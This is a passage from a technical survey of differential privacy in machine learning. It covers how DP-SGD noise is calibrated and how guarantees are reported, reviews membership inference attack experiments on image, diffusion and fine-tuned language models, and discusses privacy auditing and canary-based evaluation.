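1. Using ε alone, e^ε × 1% + δ must be at most 10%, so ε can be at most 2.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The normal approximation then gives σ ≈ 1.9.
2. Using the trade-off curve, μ can be at most Φ⁻¹(0.10) + 2.33 = 1.04. This needs only σ ≈ 1.16, and the resulting run has an ε of about 4.6.

Both runs meet the target, and the second uses about 40% less noise. In simulations, Kulynych and colleagues cut the noise by up to half. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive, accuracy rose by as much as 18 points at the same guaranteed attack rate.

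The gain comes entirely from better accounting. A run with σ = 1.16 does leak more than one with σ = 1.9, but it still meets the target. The single (ε, δ) pair understated the protection, so the developer added more noise than the target required. Someone who already uses the full curve to set the noise gains nothing.

Choosing the noise level by the attacker's maximum advantage allowed even larger reductions, up to a factor of 3.5, but Kulynych and colleagues warn against it. At a target advantage of 0.5, some private algorithms calibrated this way would allow a true-positive rate about 30 percentage points higher, at a 10% false-positive rate, than they would under the usual method. The increase is smaller for Gaussian noise, but it occurs at the low false-positive rates where attacks do the most harm.

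Kulynych and colleagues leave open which TPR and FPR a developer should accept, and whether the 5% significance level common in science would satisfy data protection law.

### Reporting a guarantee and judging it

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report μ instead of ε. One reason is that a smaller ε can go with weaker privacy if δ differs. For example, Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31). Such mismatches are common because developers usually set δ according to dataset size. Values of μ are comparable across datasets, and anyone can convert them into attack rates.

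The proposal suits DP-SGD but not every private algorithm. A single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero doesn't imply any finite μ, so the developer has to know the mechanism. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) compare Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, at equal variance. Laplace noise gives the attacker a lower TPR at a 1% FPR, but its μ is higher (1.03 against 0.71). Comparing the two by μ would mislead someone who cares about low false-positive rates.

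Terada and colleagues instead ask which ε, with δ = 0, would give the same TPR limit at a stated FPR. At low FPRs, this is ln(TPR/FPR). For the running example, it is ln(15.5) = 2.7 at a 1% FPR and 2.0 at a 5% FPR. They apply the method to the 2020 US Census, whose published ε of 19.61 drew criticism. The Census Bureau's noise limits an attacker as much as an ε of 4.25 would at a 1% FPR, or 2.94 at 5%. These figures apply only at the stated FPRs and, unlike the original guarantee, cannot be added across data releases.

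No agreed threshold separates an acceptable ε from an unacceptable one. Kulynych and colleagues, citing a 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, give 2 to 10 as the customary range for machine learning models of practical use. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that range corresponds to TPR limits from 3.4% to 37% at a 1% FPR. The custom reflects how much accuracy developers are willing to lose as much as what protects people. Humphries and colleagues instead use a formula based on the advantage, by which an ε of 0.1 or less nearly stops membership inference, an ε near 1 gives intermediate protection, and an ε of 10 or more gives no worst-case protection.

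Citing 2025 guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, Terada and colleagues write that one (ε, δ) pair can greatly overstate what an attacker could do, but that a full curve is harder to interpret and compare.

Older recommendations for ε generally assume δ = 0, and Kulynych and Honkela show how to convert them to μ. They match the two kinds of guarantee on the TPR-to-FPR ratio, precision, and ε at a small δ. Dividing the recommended ε by 5 gives a cautious μ on all three measures, while dividing by 3 is enough if very rare events don't matter. Dividing by 5 converts a recommendation of ε = 1 to μ = 0.2, which limits the TPR to 1.7% at a 1% FPR.

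### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers each piece of training data that gets its own clipped gradient. In an image classifier, this is normally one picture. In a language model, it is usually one sequence of text, so a long document or one person's emails may be split across many sequences, each with its own guarantee.

If a person contributed k records, a μ for one record becomes kμ for the person. In the running example, someone with two records has a μ of 2.62. An attacker could find up to 62% of such people at a 1% FPR, compared with 15.5% of those with one record. With five records, μ is 6.55 and almost no protection remains. Exact duplicates come closest to the kμ bound. Humphries and colleagues describe the extreme case, a training set of n identical records, where the factor e^ε becomes e^(nε).

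Removing duplicates helps, but it doesn't cover different records about the same person. To protect the person, a developer has to treat all their records as one unit and clip the combined gradient, which lowers accuracy. If the 50,000 records in the running example came from 5,000 people, sampling 50 people per step would keep q at 0.01 and μ at 1.31, but each noisy sum would contain about 50 clipped gradients instead of 500, with the same amount of noise.

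Records can also resemble each other without belonging to the same person. Humphries and colleagues considered a model trained on patients from one hospital, with non-members from other hospitals. The proven bounds don't apply there, because they assume that members and non-members come from the same population. In one experiment they sorted census records into two clusters, trained models on one and took the non-members from the other. Standard attacks did far better than on randomly split data, even against models trained with differential privacy.

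Izzo and colleagues explain why no training method can prevent this. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure only for patients with a certain chronic disease, and the disease changes how blood pressure depends on other measurements. Anyone can check whether a person fits the model's pattern and so guess whether that person has the disease. A model that concealed the pattern would be useless. Differential privacy limits what the model reveals because one person's record was in the data, but not what it reveals about people like them.

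## What do attacks achieve in experiments as epsilon shrinks?

Attacks usually lose most of their success in experiments while ε is still far too large for the guarantee to rule out a successful attack. By ε = 10 they do little better than guessing, although the guarantee would still allow a TPR of 37% at a 1% FPR. Many models trained at ε = 10 have also lost much of their accuracy. Some of these failed attacks are weak evidence of privacy because the model had learned too little to leak much.

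### The bleak result of 2019

Early users of DP-SGD tended to choose ε for accuracy, with little idea of how much protection it left. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, trained logistic regression models and neural networks on two datasets over a range of ε and estimated how many training records attacks could expose. They also surveyed earlier work and found that private models for simple two-class problems had worked well with ε between 0.05 and 1, but harder problems needed much more. One deep-learning system needed an ε proportional to the size of the model, which could run to a few million.

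They concluded that settings with little loss of accuracy gave little effective privacy, and settings with strong privacy gave useless models. They also found that newer definitions of differential privacy, which let a developer add less noise for the same stated ε, increased the measured leakage. This is expected, because an attack's success depends on the noise added, regardless of the ε the developer reports.

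Attacks and training methods have both improved since then. Later experiments complicate the first half of the conclusion and support the second half on some datasets but not others.

### Four datasets at four noise levels

Brännvall trained models with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Purchase (the shopping records) and Location (a small table of places that people visited). The clipping norm was 10, and the noise multipliers were 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Each target model had 64 shadow models trained with the same protection, and the results are averages over 32 repetitions.

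The table gives the best result from any of four attacks: LiRA, BASE (equivalent to RMIA here) and two versions of Brännvall's own attack, BaVarIA. BaVarIA works like LiRA but stabilizes its estimate of each example's spread by blending it with an average over all examples.

| Dataset | σ | Test accuracy | ε | Best AUC | Best TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 76.1% | none | 0.776 | 15.6% |
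| | 0.01 | 71.6% | over 1,000,000 | 0.678 | 4.9% |
| | 0.1 | 71.2% | over 10,000 | 0.645 | 3.8% |
| | 1 | 54.1% | 6.7 | 0.526 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 40.0% | none | 0.744 | 9.3% |
| | 0.01 | 27.7% | over 1,000,000 | 0.620 | 2.8% |
| | 0.1 | 26.4% | over 10,000 | 0.607 | 2.4% |
| | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1 | 0.522 | 1.2% |
| Location | 0 | 66.4% | none | 0.825 | 15.3% |
| | 0.01 | 64.6% | over 100,000 | 0.743 | 8.4% |
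| | 0.1 | 55.8% | over 1,000 | 0.642 | 3.6% |
| | 1 | 7.1% | 8.9 | 0.535 | 1.5% |
| Purchase | 0 | 89.6% | none | 0.553 | 2.1% |
| | 0.01 | 87.3% | over 1,000,000 | 0.550 | 1.7% |
| | 0.1 | 86.4% | over 1,000 | 0.541 | 1.6% |
| | 1 | 77.3% | 5.7 | 0.522 | 1.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the best attack without noise beat guessing by 14.6 points. Noise of σ = 0.01 removed nearly three quarters of that advantage and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, but ε was still above a million. Raising σ from 0.1 to 1 brought ε down to 6.7 and lowered accuracy by another 17 points, while the attack's true positive rate fell only from 3.8% to 1.3%. A developer who judged privacy by these attacks alone would stop at σ = 0.01 or 0.1 and have no useful privacy guarantee.

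The sweep therefore contradicts part of the 2019 conclusion, because settings that lowered accuracy only modestly still made attacks much less successful. The other part held for CIFAR-100 and Location, where models with a single-digit ε were less than 10% accurate. It did not hold for Purchase, which kept 77% accuracy at ε = 5.7. Purchase had about 100,000 training records per model and Location only about 2,500, which fits the privacy accounting, since it favours large datasets. Purchase also leaked very little to begin with, so DP-SGD had little to remove.

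The first step of the sweep is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the baseline models were trained with clipping. Brännvall labels the σ = 0 rows "Baseline" but writes that only σ varies within each dataset, which implies that they were. If so, a trace of noise cut the CIFAR-10 TPR by more than two thirds. If not, clipping may have caused much of the drop, as it did in several earlier experiments.

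The accuracy figures also understate how much private training lowers accuracy. Switching from batch to group normalisation and changing the batch sizes and learning rates had already lowered accuracy by 12.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 27.5 points on CIFAR-100 compared with Brännvall's ordinary models. Models trained to a single-digit ε were about 35 points less accurate than those ordinary models on CIFAR-10 and 58 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

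### The best attack changes with the noise

As noise increases, simpler attacks overtake LiRA. In Brännvall's sweep, which covered four datasets, BASE had the highest AUC on one with no noise, two at σ = 0.01, three at σ = 0.1 and all four at σ = 1. LiRA needs four estimates per example, while BASE needs only one. When noise has nearly erased the difference between members and non-members, the errors in LiRA's estimates outweigh the difference that remains.

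The differences between attacks are small, but they affect whether a model appears to leak. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, LiRA had an AUC of 0.509 and a TPR of 1.0%, which looks like no leakage. BASE had an AUC of 0.526 and a TPR of 1.3%.

Both are far below the proven limit. At ε = 6.7 and Brännvall's δ of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, the normal approximation gives a μ of about 1.5, which allows a TPR of up to 21% at a 1% FPR and an AUC of up to 0.86.

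### A red-team exercise on genetic data

In 2025 NIST ran an exercise in which outside teams attacked models trained on soybean genes. Four clients each trained a network to predict which of four seed colours a plant has from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker played a dishonest central server that could query every client's model and knew which records one client had trained on. For each of 73 test records, the attacker had to name the client that had trained on it or answer that none had.

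De Carvalho Bertoli had the highest score in the membership track for both the models without DP and those with ε = 200. The winning attack trains seven standard classifiers to guess membership from the model's output probabilities. A final classifier, trained on data from the client whose membership list the attacker knows, combines their scores with the record's loss.

For that one client, de Carvalho Bertoli also measured TPR at a low FPR and compared the combined attack with a simpler one that uses only the loss. The simpler attack is labeled LiRA in the results, but it uses no shadow models and compares each loss with those of known non-members.

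| Privacy level | Test records assigned correctly | Combined attack, TPR at 1% FPR | Loss-only attack, TPR at 1% FPR | Accuracy in a federated simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 53.4% | 46.2% | 92.3% | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38.4% | 30.8% | 0% | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 24.7% | 0% | 0% | 16–47% |

Random assignment would get about 26% of the 73 records right, or 19 records, give or take four. The combined attack got 39 right without DP, 28 at ε = 200 and 18 at ε = 10. The result at ε = 200 is probably more than luck. At ε = 10 the attack did no better than guessing. Several rival entries also scored slightly higher than the overall winner at that setting.

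The TPR figures come from much less data, only 13 members and 103 non-members. A TPR of 30.8% means the attack identified four of the 13 members, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 61%. Identifying none of the 13 is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%, so the zeros at ε = 10 do not show that the attack had become harmless.

The ranking of the two attacks reversed. Without DP, the loss alone found 12 of the 13 members and the combined attack found six. At ε = 200, the loss alone found none and the combined attack found four. De Carvalho Bertoli's explanation is that the seven classifiers divide up the model's outputs differently and so make partly independent mistakes. This is plausible, but four records are little evidence for it. An auditor who tested the ε = 200 models with the loss alone would have missed the four members that the combined attack found.

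Differences besides ε affected the comparison with the unprotected models, which used batch normalisation and the Adamax optimiser, while the private ones used layer normalisation and ordinary SGD. The comparison between ε = 200 and ε = 10 is cleaner, because both had the same design and clipping norm. All the attacked models trained for 100 passes over very small datasets, which encourages overfitting and helps the attacker.

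The accuracy column comes from a separate simulation in which a server combined the clients' models over 50 rounds. At ε = 10, accuracy ranged from 16% to 47%, depending on how much each client trained between rounds. Guessing among the four colours would give 25%. The models that resisted the attack at ε = 10 may therefore have learned little about seed colour.

### Do the loss distributions really merge?

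De Carvalho Bertoli's diagram illustrates loss curves moving together as ε falls, but it contains no measurements. The AUC of an attack that applies one loss threshold to every example measures how much the curves overlap. At an AUC of 0.5, a lower loss no longer indicates that an example was in the training set.

*DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) reports this AUC for image diffusion models at several values of ε. The models had the same architecture and were trained for the same number of passes on 1,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. A diffusion model's training loss is its error in predicting the noise added to an image. No person appeared in both the member and non-member photographs.

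Do and Alabi also built a stronger attack, DIME, from the mathematics of an ideal diffusion model. Given a noisy image, the ideal model reconstructs a weighted average of its training images, giving the most weight to those closest to the input. If the candidate image was in the training data, the average tends to fall on it. For a non-member, the average usually falls elsewhere, but in a dense cluster of similar images it can land close to the candidate by chance. DIME therefore measures how far the reconstruction is from the candidate and how widely the contributing training images are spread around it. It estimates both from a few queries and needs no shadow models. Against a CIFAR-10 diffusion model trained without DP, it found 50.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 17% for the best earlier attack.

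On the CelebA models the two attacks performed as follows:

| Training | Loss threshold, AUC | Loss threshold, TPR at 1% FPR | DIME, AUC | DIME, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.754 | 10.2% | 0.869 | 22.4% |
| ε = 10 | 0.509 | 1.4% | 0.529 | 0.8% |
| ε = 4 | 0.518 | 1.4% | 0.515 | 1.2% |
| ε = 1 | 0.521 | 1.0% | 0.517 | 0.4% |

If both loss distributions were normal with equal spread, an AUC of 0.754 would mean their centres were about one standard deviation apart, while the AUCs under DP would mean they were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The two histograms were already indistinguishable by this test at ε = 10.

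Three other attacks gave similar results, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52. None of the five attacks did steadily worse as ε fell from 10 to 1, and the loss-threshold attack did slightly better. With 500 members and 500 non-members in the test, chance would move an AUC by about 0.02 either way, which is enough to explain the differences. The experiment therefore cannot rank the three privacy levels. Finding where leakage begins would require testing values of ε well above 10.

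The experiment's main weakness is that it doesn't measure image quality. A thousand images is very little data for DP-SGD, so the generator may have learned only a blur, which would reveal nothing about individual faces. All five attacks also apply the same threshold to every image, so they could miss a few photographs with severe privacy leakage.

### Language models fine-tuned on private text

Most work on private language models concerns fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model trained on public text and trains it further on sensitive text. The privacy guarantee covers only the sensitive text. Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 10,000 news items. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, with three methods that need less computation. LoRA freezes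 the original model and trains small added matrices, while prefix-tuning and P-tuning train a short sequence of artificial input that steers the model.

Their attack generates text with the target model, trains a reference model on that text, and compares how the two models respond to small changes in a candidate record. Without DP, it reached an AUC of 0.978 against full fine-tuning and more than 0.8 against LoRA, but only about 0.6 against the other two methods. With DP, the AUC fell to about 0.58 for all four methods, and lowering ε further hardly changed it.

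That floor of 0.58 is odd because the trade-off curve caps the AUC at about 0.576 when ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If the attack still scored 0.58 there, an attacker who could only query the model would have matched the theoretical best attacker, who sees every update. More likely, the attack was detecting something besides membership. Du and colleagues took members from the dataset's training split and non-members from its test split, and a slight difference between the two would produce a floor that more noise could not lower.

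They also planted a secret code in a set of Wikipedia articles and repeated it until it made up 0.25% of the training examples, or roughly 90 copies. Without DP, the fully fine-tuned and LoRA models could reproduce the code. At ε = 50 it was much harder to extract, even though the guarantee covers only one copy. Smaller values of ε made extraction only slightly harder.

Text quality fell as ε shrank. Du and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is computed from the average loss per word fragment and is better when lower. Quality fell least with full fine-tuning and LoRA, and it fell so much with prefix-tuning that they advise against using that method with DP.

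Newer attacks also do little better than chance against small models fine-tuned with DP. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) introduces an attack based on how much a candidate's loss falls when the prompt contains similar text. A member's loss falls less, because the model has already learned most of what that text could add. The paper compares ten attacks on Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned with LoRA and DP. Every AUC was between 0.50 and 0.54 at ε = 10, 50 and 100. All ten attacks had a higher AUC at ε = 100 than at ε = 10, but by at most 0.013. The test did not include a matching model without DP, so it can't separate DP's protection from LoRA's.

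LoRA alone can greatly reduce attack success. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack on GPT-2 that detected 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning on a set of news summaries and 1.5% after LoRA on the same data, with no DP in either case. If an attack detects fewer members in a private LoRA model than in a fully fine-tuned model without DP, the difference may therefore be due to LoRA rather than DP.

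*Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) allows a fairer comparison. A diffusion language model fills in masked words throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right. The attack masks many random parts of a candidate text and counts how often the fine-tuned model predicts the missing words better than the original model did. The paper reports results for LoRA models trained with and without DP. The non-private models differ in rank, which sets the number of trainable parameters. The next table orders all the models by perplexity.

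| Training | Perplexity | AUC | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no DP | 12.04 | 0.850 | 58.6% |
| **LoRA with DP, ε = 20** | **12.35** | **0.607** | **17.6%** |
| LoRA, rank 2048, no DP | 12.38 | 0.726 | 32.1% |
| LoRA, rank 1024, no DP | 12.61 | 0.638 | 21.8% |
| **LoRA with DP, ε = 10** | **12.74** | **0.548** | **12.8%** |
| LoRA, rank 512, no DP | 12.95 | 0.571 | 14.2% |
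| **LoRA with DP, ε = 1** | **13.18** | **0.502** | **10.9%** |
| LoRA, rank 256, no DP | 13.27 | 0.528 | 10.6% |
| **LoRA with DP, ε = 0.01** | **13.46** | **0.497** | **9.8%** |

Training at ε = 20 appears to cut the AUC by 0.24 compared with full fine-tuning, but by only 0.12 compared with the LoRA model with nearly the same perplexity, so LoRA accounts for about half of the apparent benefit. DP still does better than shrinking the adapter, since the private models at ε = 20, 10 and 1 each have a lower perplexity and a lower AUC than the non-private model listed just below them. The private and non-private models may differ in more than noise, so this compares whole training recipes.

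This is also one of the few experiments in which leakage falls step by step within the range of ε that developers use. The attack performs well above chance at ε = 20, slightly above it at ε = 10 and indistinguishably from guessing at ε = 1.

### The same epsilon with different leakage

All of these experiments use one or a few training recipes for each ε. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the recipe matters. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with LoRA at ε = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. For each ε, they tried many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise to keep ε the same. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement on held-out text, so that a model couldn't look private merely because it had failed to learn.

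In one set of runs, the private data were profiles of invented authors, and the test was whether the model could name an author's genre. At ε = 8, some 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models gave the right genre for more than 80% of authors, while others did so for very few. Both the average leakage and the spread between training recipes rose with ε. Leakage varied much less between reruns of the same recipe with different random choices than between recipes.

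Such high leakage at ε = 8 is consistent with the guarantee. The dataset contained four paraphrased versions of the original records, so at least four records revealed each author's genre. μ can rise from about 1.7 for one record to 6.7 for four, which leaves almost no protection.

In a regression on these results, leakage increased with the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate. The learning rate has no effect on ε, and in the linear picture it doesn't help a membership attack either. But success at naming a genre depends on how far training has moved the model towards the fact. A higher learning rate moves it further, which probably explains part of the difference.

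Based on these results, Hu and colleagues warn that a regulator should not approve every model with an ε of 8 or less just because one model with ε = 8 had acceptable leakage. Another developer could use a different recipe, reach ε = 4 and release a model that leaks more than the one tested.

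## Why can a large epsilon still protect, and whom does it leave exposed?

A large ε can still protect most people because real attackers know and see less than the privacy proof assumes, and most records are harder to detect than the proof's worst case. Unusual records, such as mislabelled or atypical images, get much less protection, and averages over a dataset hide this.

At ε = 7 with δ = 0, the bound allows an attacker to guess membership correctly up to 99.9% of the time. In experiments, attacks on models with such values often do little better than chance, and some failed even at ε above 1,000. Part of the discrepancy comes from looking at ε alone. For DP-SGD at ε = 8, the full trade-off curve limits an attacker to identifying 25.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. But most attacks also do much worse than that curve allows.

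### An attacker who does not know the other records

Differential privacy has to hold even against an attacker who knows every record except the target. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) define a weaker condition, practical membership privacy, for an attacker who knows a pool of 2n records and knows that the training set is a random half of it. The condition limits how much the probability of any output can differ between training sets with and without the target. That probability averages over the unknown records as well as the algorithm's noise.

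With a practical parameter of ε̃, the attacker is right at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε̃)) of the time. Differential privacy gives the same formula with ε in place of ε̃, but ε̃ can be much smaller. In the paper's main example, an algorithm with ε = 7.5 has ε̃ = 0.1, so the limit on the attacker's success falls from 99.9% to 52.5%.

An attacker's uncertainty about the other records works like extra noise. Suppose a developer releases one sum of contributions from 50,000 records, each clipped to norm C, and adds noise with a standard deviation of C. An attacker who knows all the other records looks for a shift of C, so the ratio of shift to noise is 1. Now suppose the attacker knows only the pool of 100,000 records that the data came from, and that contributions along the target's direction vary between records with a standard deviation of 0.01C. Not knowing which half was used adds a spread of about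 1.6C, which lowers the ratio to 0.53. If no other record contributes anything along the target's direction, the ratio stays at 1.

The evidence comes from much simpler algorithms than DP-SGD. The ε = 7.5 example holds only for certain pools and concerns the exponential mechanism, which picks one option from a list and favours options with a low loss on the data. Lowy and colleagues simulated this mechanism with only six training records, because the computation grows exponentially with their number. In one simulation, ε was 28.5 and ε̃ was 2.14, which still lets an attacker be right 89% of the time. Most of that reduction came from the data being easier to protect than the worst case, since this pool's ε was already only 5 against an attacker who knew all the other records. In another simulation, with two extreme outliers in the pool, the attacker's ignorance of the other records accounted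 for nearly all of the reduction, from 10 to 0.123.

They also analysed a noisy average of 100 records, using the same Gaussian noise as DP-SGD. When ε for the pool was 10, ε̃ stayed below 0.9. But they set δ to 0.01, which is one divided by the number of records and larger than is usually advised. They did not analyse a training run with thousands of noisy steps, so the result does not establish that a DP-SGD model with ε = 7.5 is as private as one with ε = 0.1.

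Practical membership privacy guarantees also can't be added across releases, as differential privacy guarantees can, because an attacker may learn more about the other records from each new release. Lowy and colleagues recommend using practical membership privacy to interpret ε, not to replace differential privacy.

### Granting the attacker's powers one at a time

The proof for DP-SGD also lets the attacker see every noisy update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) explains that developers do not usually release intermediate models, but that theorists have few ways to prove a better bound without this assumption. An audit can measure how much the assumption matters. The auditor attacks the training algorithm with a chosen set of powers and converts the attack's success into a lower bound on ε:

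ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack finds half of the members at a 1% false positive rate, ε is at least 3.9, so a developer's claim of ε = 2 would be wrong.

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) audited models trained on MNIST at ε = 2. One algorithm built two datasets that differed in a single example, and another guessed which of them had produced the model. When the attacker could design the dataset, control the target's gradient and watch every step, the measured ε matched the proven value of 2. A tighter analysis therefore cannot prove a lower ε for DP-SGD in general without new assumptions about the attacker.

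The measured ε was much lower when attackers had more realistic powers. Seeing all the intermediate models helped them surprisingly little compared with seeing only the final one, so control over the data and gradients probably explains most of the difference. Participants in federated learning have some of that control because they send in gradients themselves. Outsiders don't have it when a company computes its own gradients and releases only the finished model.

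Later audits needed fewer artificial conditions or less computation. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) obtained tight estimates on ordinary datasets from only two training runs, provided the attacker saw every update. Much of this efficiency came from using the whole trade-off curve. An attack with a TPR of 74.4% and an FPR of 25.6% proves only ε ≥ 1.07 by the formula above. If the auditor knows the curve is Gaussian, the same rates give μ = 1.31, or ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) needed only one run because it planted many canaries at once, but its estimates are looser.

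In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) let the attacker choose the model's starting parameters but see only the final model's outputs. DP-SGD's privacy proof holds for any starting point, so they chose one that already fitted ordinary records. Those records then had very small gradients, which made the target's gradient stand out.

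The table compares these results with an audit from the linear analysis described earlier. In that audit, Steinke and colleagues planted canaries in ordinary CIFAR-10 training.

| Audit | What the attacker controls | What the attacker sees | Proven ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Dataset and target's gradient | Every step | 2 | about 2 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 1,000 CIFAR-10 records | Starting parameters and target | Final model's outputs | 10 | 6.95 |
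| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, all of CIFAR-10 | Starting parameters and target | Final model's outputs | 10 | 4.96 |
| Steinke and colleagues, 2024 | Target | Final model | 8 | 1.7 |

*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) found that Annamalai and De Cristofaro had tried many attack thresholds in their audit and reported the one that gave the highest bound, without correcting for having chosen it on the same scores. The best valid method gave a bound 74% lower at a proven ε of 1, but only 12% lower at ε = 10. The audit is therefore weak evidence about small ε but still good evidence about large ε.

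Keeping the intermediate models secret therefore does not guarantee much protection, because leakage rises towards the proven limit when the other records' gradients stop interfering with the target's. Fine-tuning a public model may come closer to this condition than training from scratch, because the public model may already fit most of the private records well.

### Records that resemble others

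The proof assumes a target whose gradient has the full length C at every step. A record with a shorter gradient gets more protection. If its gradient is never longer than C/2, the noise is at least twice as large relative to its contribution, which protects it at least as much as doubling σ would. In the running example, that record has an ε of about 2, compared with 6 for the whole run. A record whose gradient is never longer than C/4 has an ε of about 0.9.

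*Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) calculated a separate ε for each record in this way. Most records had a stronger guarantee than the reported one, but records with a high training loss tended to have weaker guarantees. Groups for which the model was less accurate also had weaker guarantees.

A record with a long gradient can also be hard to detect if many others have similar gradients, because random batches without it often produce nearly the same update. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) used this in *Gradients Look Alike* to prove that DP-SGD leaks much less about many records in common benchmarks than the standard analysis allows.

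These guarantees depend on the rest of the dataset, so a developer can't promise them before collecting the data. Publishing them could also reveal something about the records. They don't protect against an attacker who can choose the other training records, and someone whose record resembles no others has only the standard ε guarantee.

A developer could instead stop training on records that stand out. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to DP-SGD that gives each record an outlier score and drops those with the most extreme scores. The score may depend on other records only through the privately trained model, so two datasets that differ in one record still differ in one record after filtering, and the proven ε does not change. In audits with planted images, the filtered models had a measured ε close to zero, and their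 accuracy hardly fell.

The true ε may be higher than that near-zero figure. Modi and colleagues say that either the filter makes training more private than theory can prove, or current audits miss some leakage because nearly all of them target plain DP-SGD. The filter still improved the measured ε when they designed canaries to evade it, but they warn that an attacker who controls gradients may do better than those canaries. Filtering also disadvantages people with unusual records, because the model learns less from them. Modi and colleagues found this effect mild when minority groups were large enough or the filter dropped few records.

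### Testing the most exposed records

If the danger is concentrated in a few records, an evaluation has to test those records. Aerni and colleagues did so with their 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, but few developers can train that many. Testing the 500 most exposed real images together gives a TPR of 63%, against 99.9% for the most exposed image alone, because exposure drops quickly after the first few images.

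They therefore use canaries that are all as exposed as the worst real record. For an ordinary classifier, 500 randomly mislabelled pictures work well. The auditor trains 64 models, puts each canary in the training data of half of them, and attacks each model using the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The canaries also have to suit the defence. Aerni and colleagues tested two networks trained by self-supervised learning, which first learns from pictures without their labels. These networks almost never memorised a wrong label, so Aerni and colleagues used pictures from another dataset as canaries. SELENA, another defence, trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then teaches a final model each record using only the models that never saw it. This protects a record on its own, but a wrong label can leak through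 a nearly identical picture. The attack found 52.7% of the mislabelled pictures when both pictures of a pair were included in the training data or left out at random, and 99.7% when the duplicate was always included.

The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10. HAMP is the low-confidence defence by Chen and Pattabiraman. RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level. Data-free distillation trains the released model only on synthetic images.

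| Training | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary images | TPR at 0.1% FPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
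| **DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,600** | **88.3%** | **0.7%** | **2.7%** |
| **DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.8 × 10⁸** | **91.1%** | **2.2%** | **9.5%** |
| **DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹** | **91.8%** | **4.8%** | **63.2%** |

Among the heuristic defences, data-free distillation scored best on ordinary images but second worst on canaries. RelaxLoss exposed three quarters of the canaries, although it had nearly merged the population histograms in the earlier experiment. DP-SGD with 91% accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times less than the heuristic defences of similar accuracy, even though its ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

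Noise alone can't explain this result. For the model with 91% accuracy, the linear limit on the ratio of shift to spread, q√T/σ, is about 23, but the measured TPR corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.8. Clipping and the ordinary randomness of training must account for most of the difference, and neither guarantees protection.

A small gain in accuracy also removed much of the protection. When Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to reach about 92% accuracy, 0.7 points above the 91% model, the TPR on canaries rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was then more accurate than DP-SGD and leaked less, though it still exposed half of its canaries. Aerni and colleagues connect this to Feldman's theorem that when data contain many rare cases, the most accurate classifier has to memorise some training labels. If the last few points of accuracy come from rare pictures, a model may not be able to learn those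 pictures without exposing them.

They tested one dataset and do not claim that their attacks or canaries are optimal.

### Does ordinary regularisation do better?

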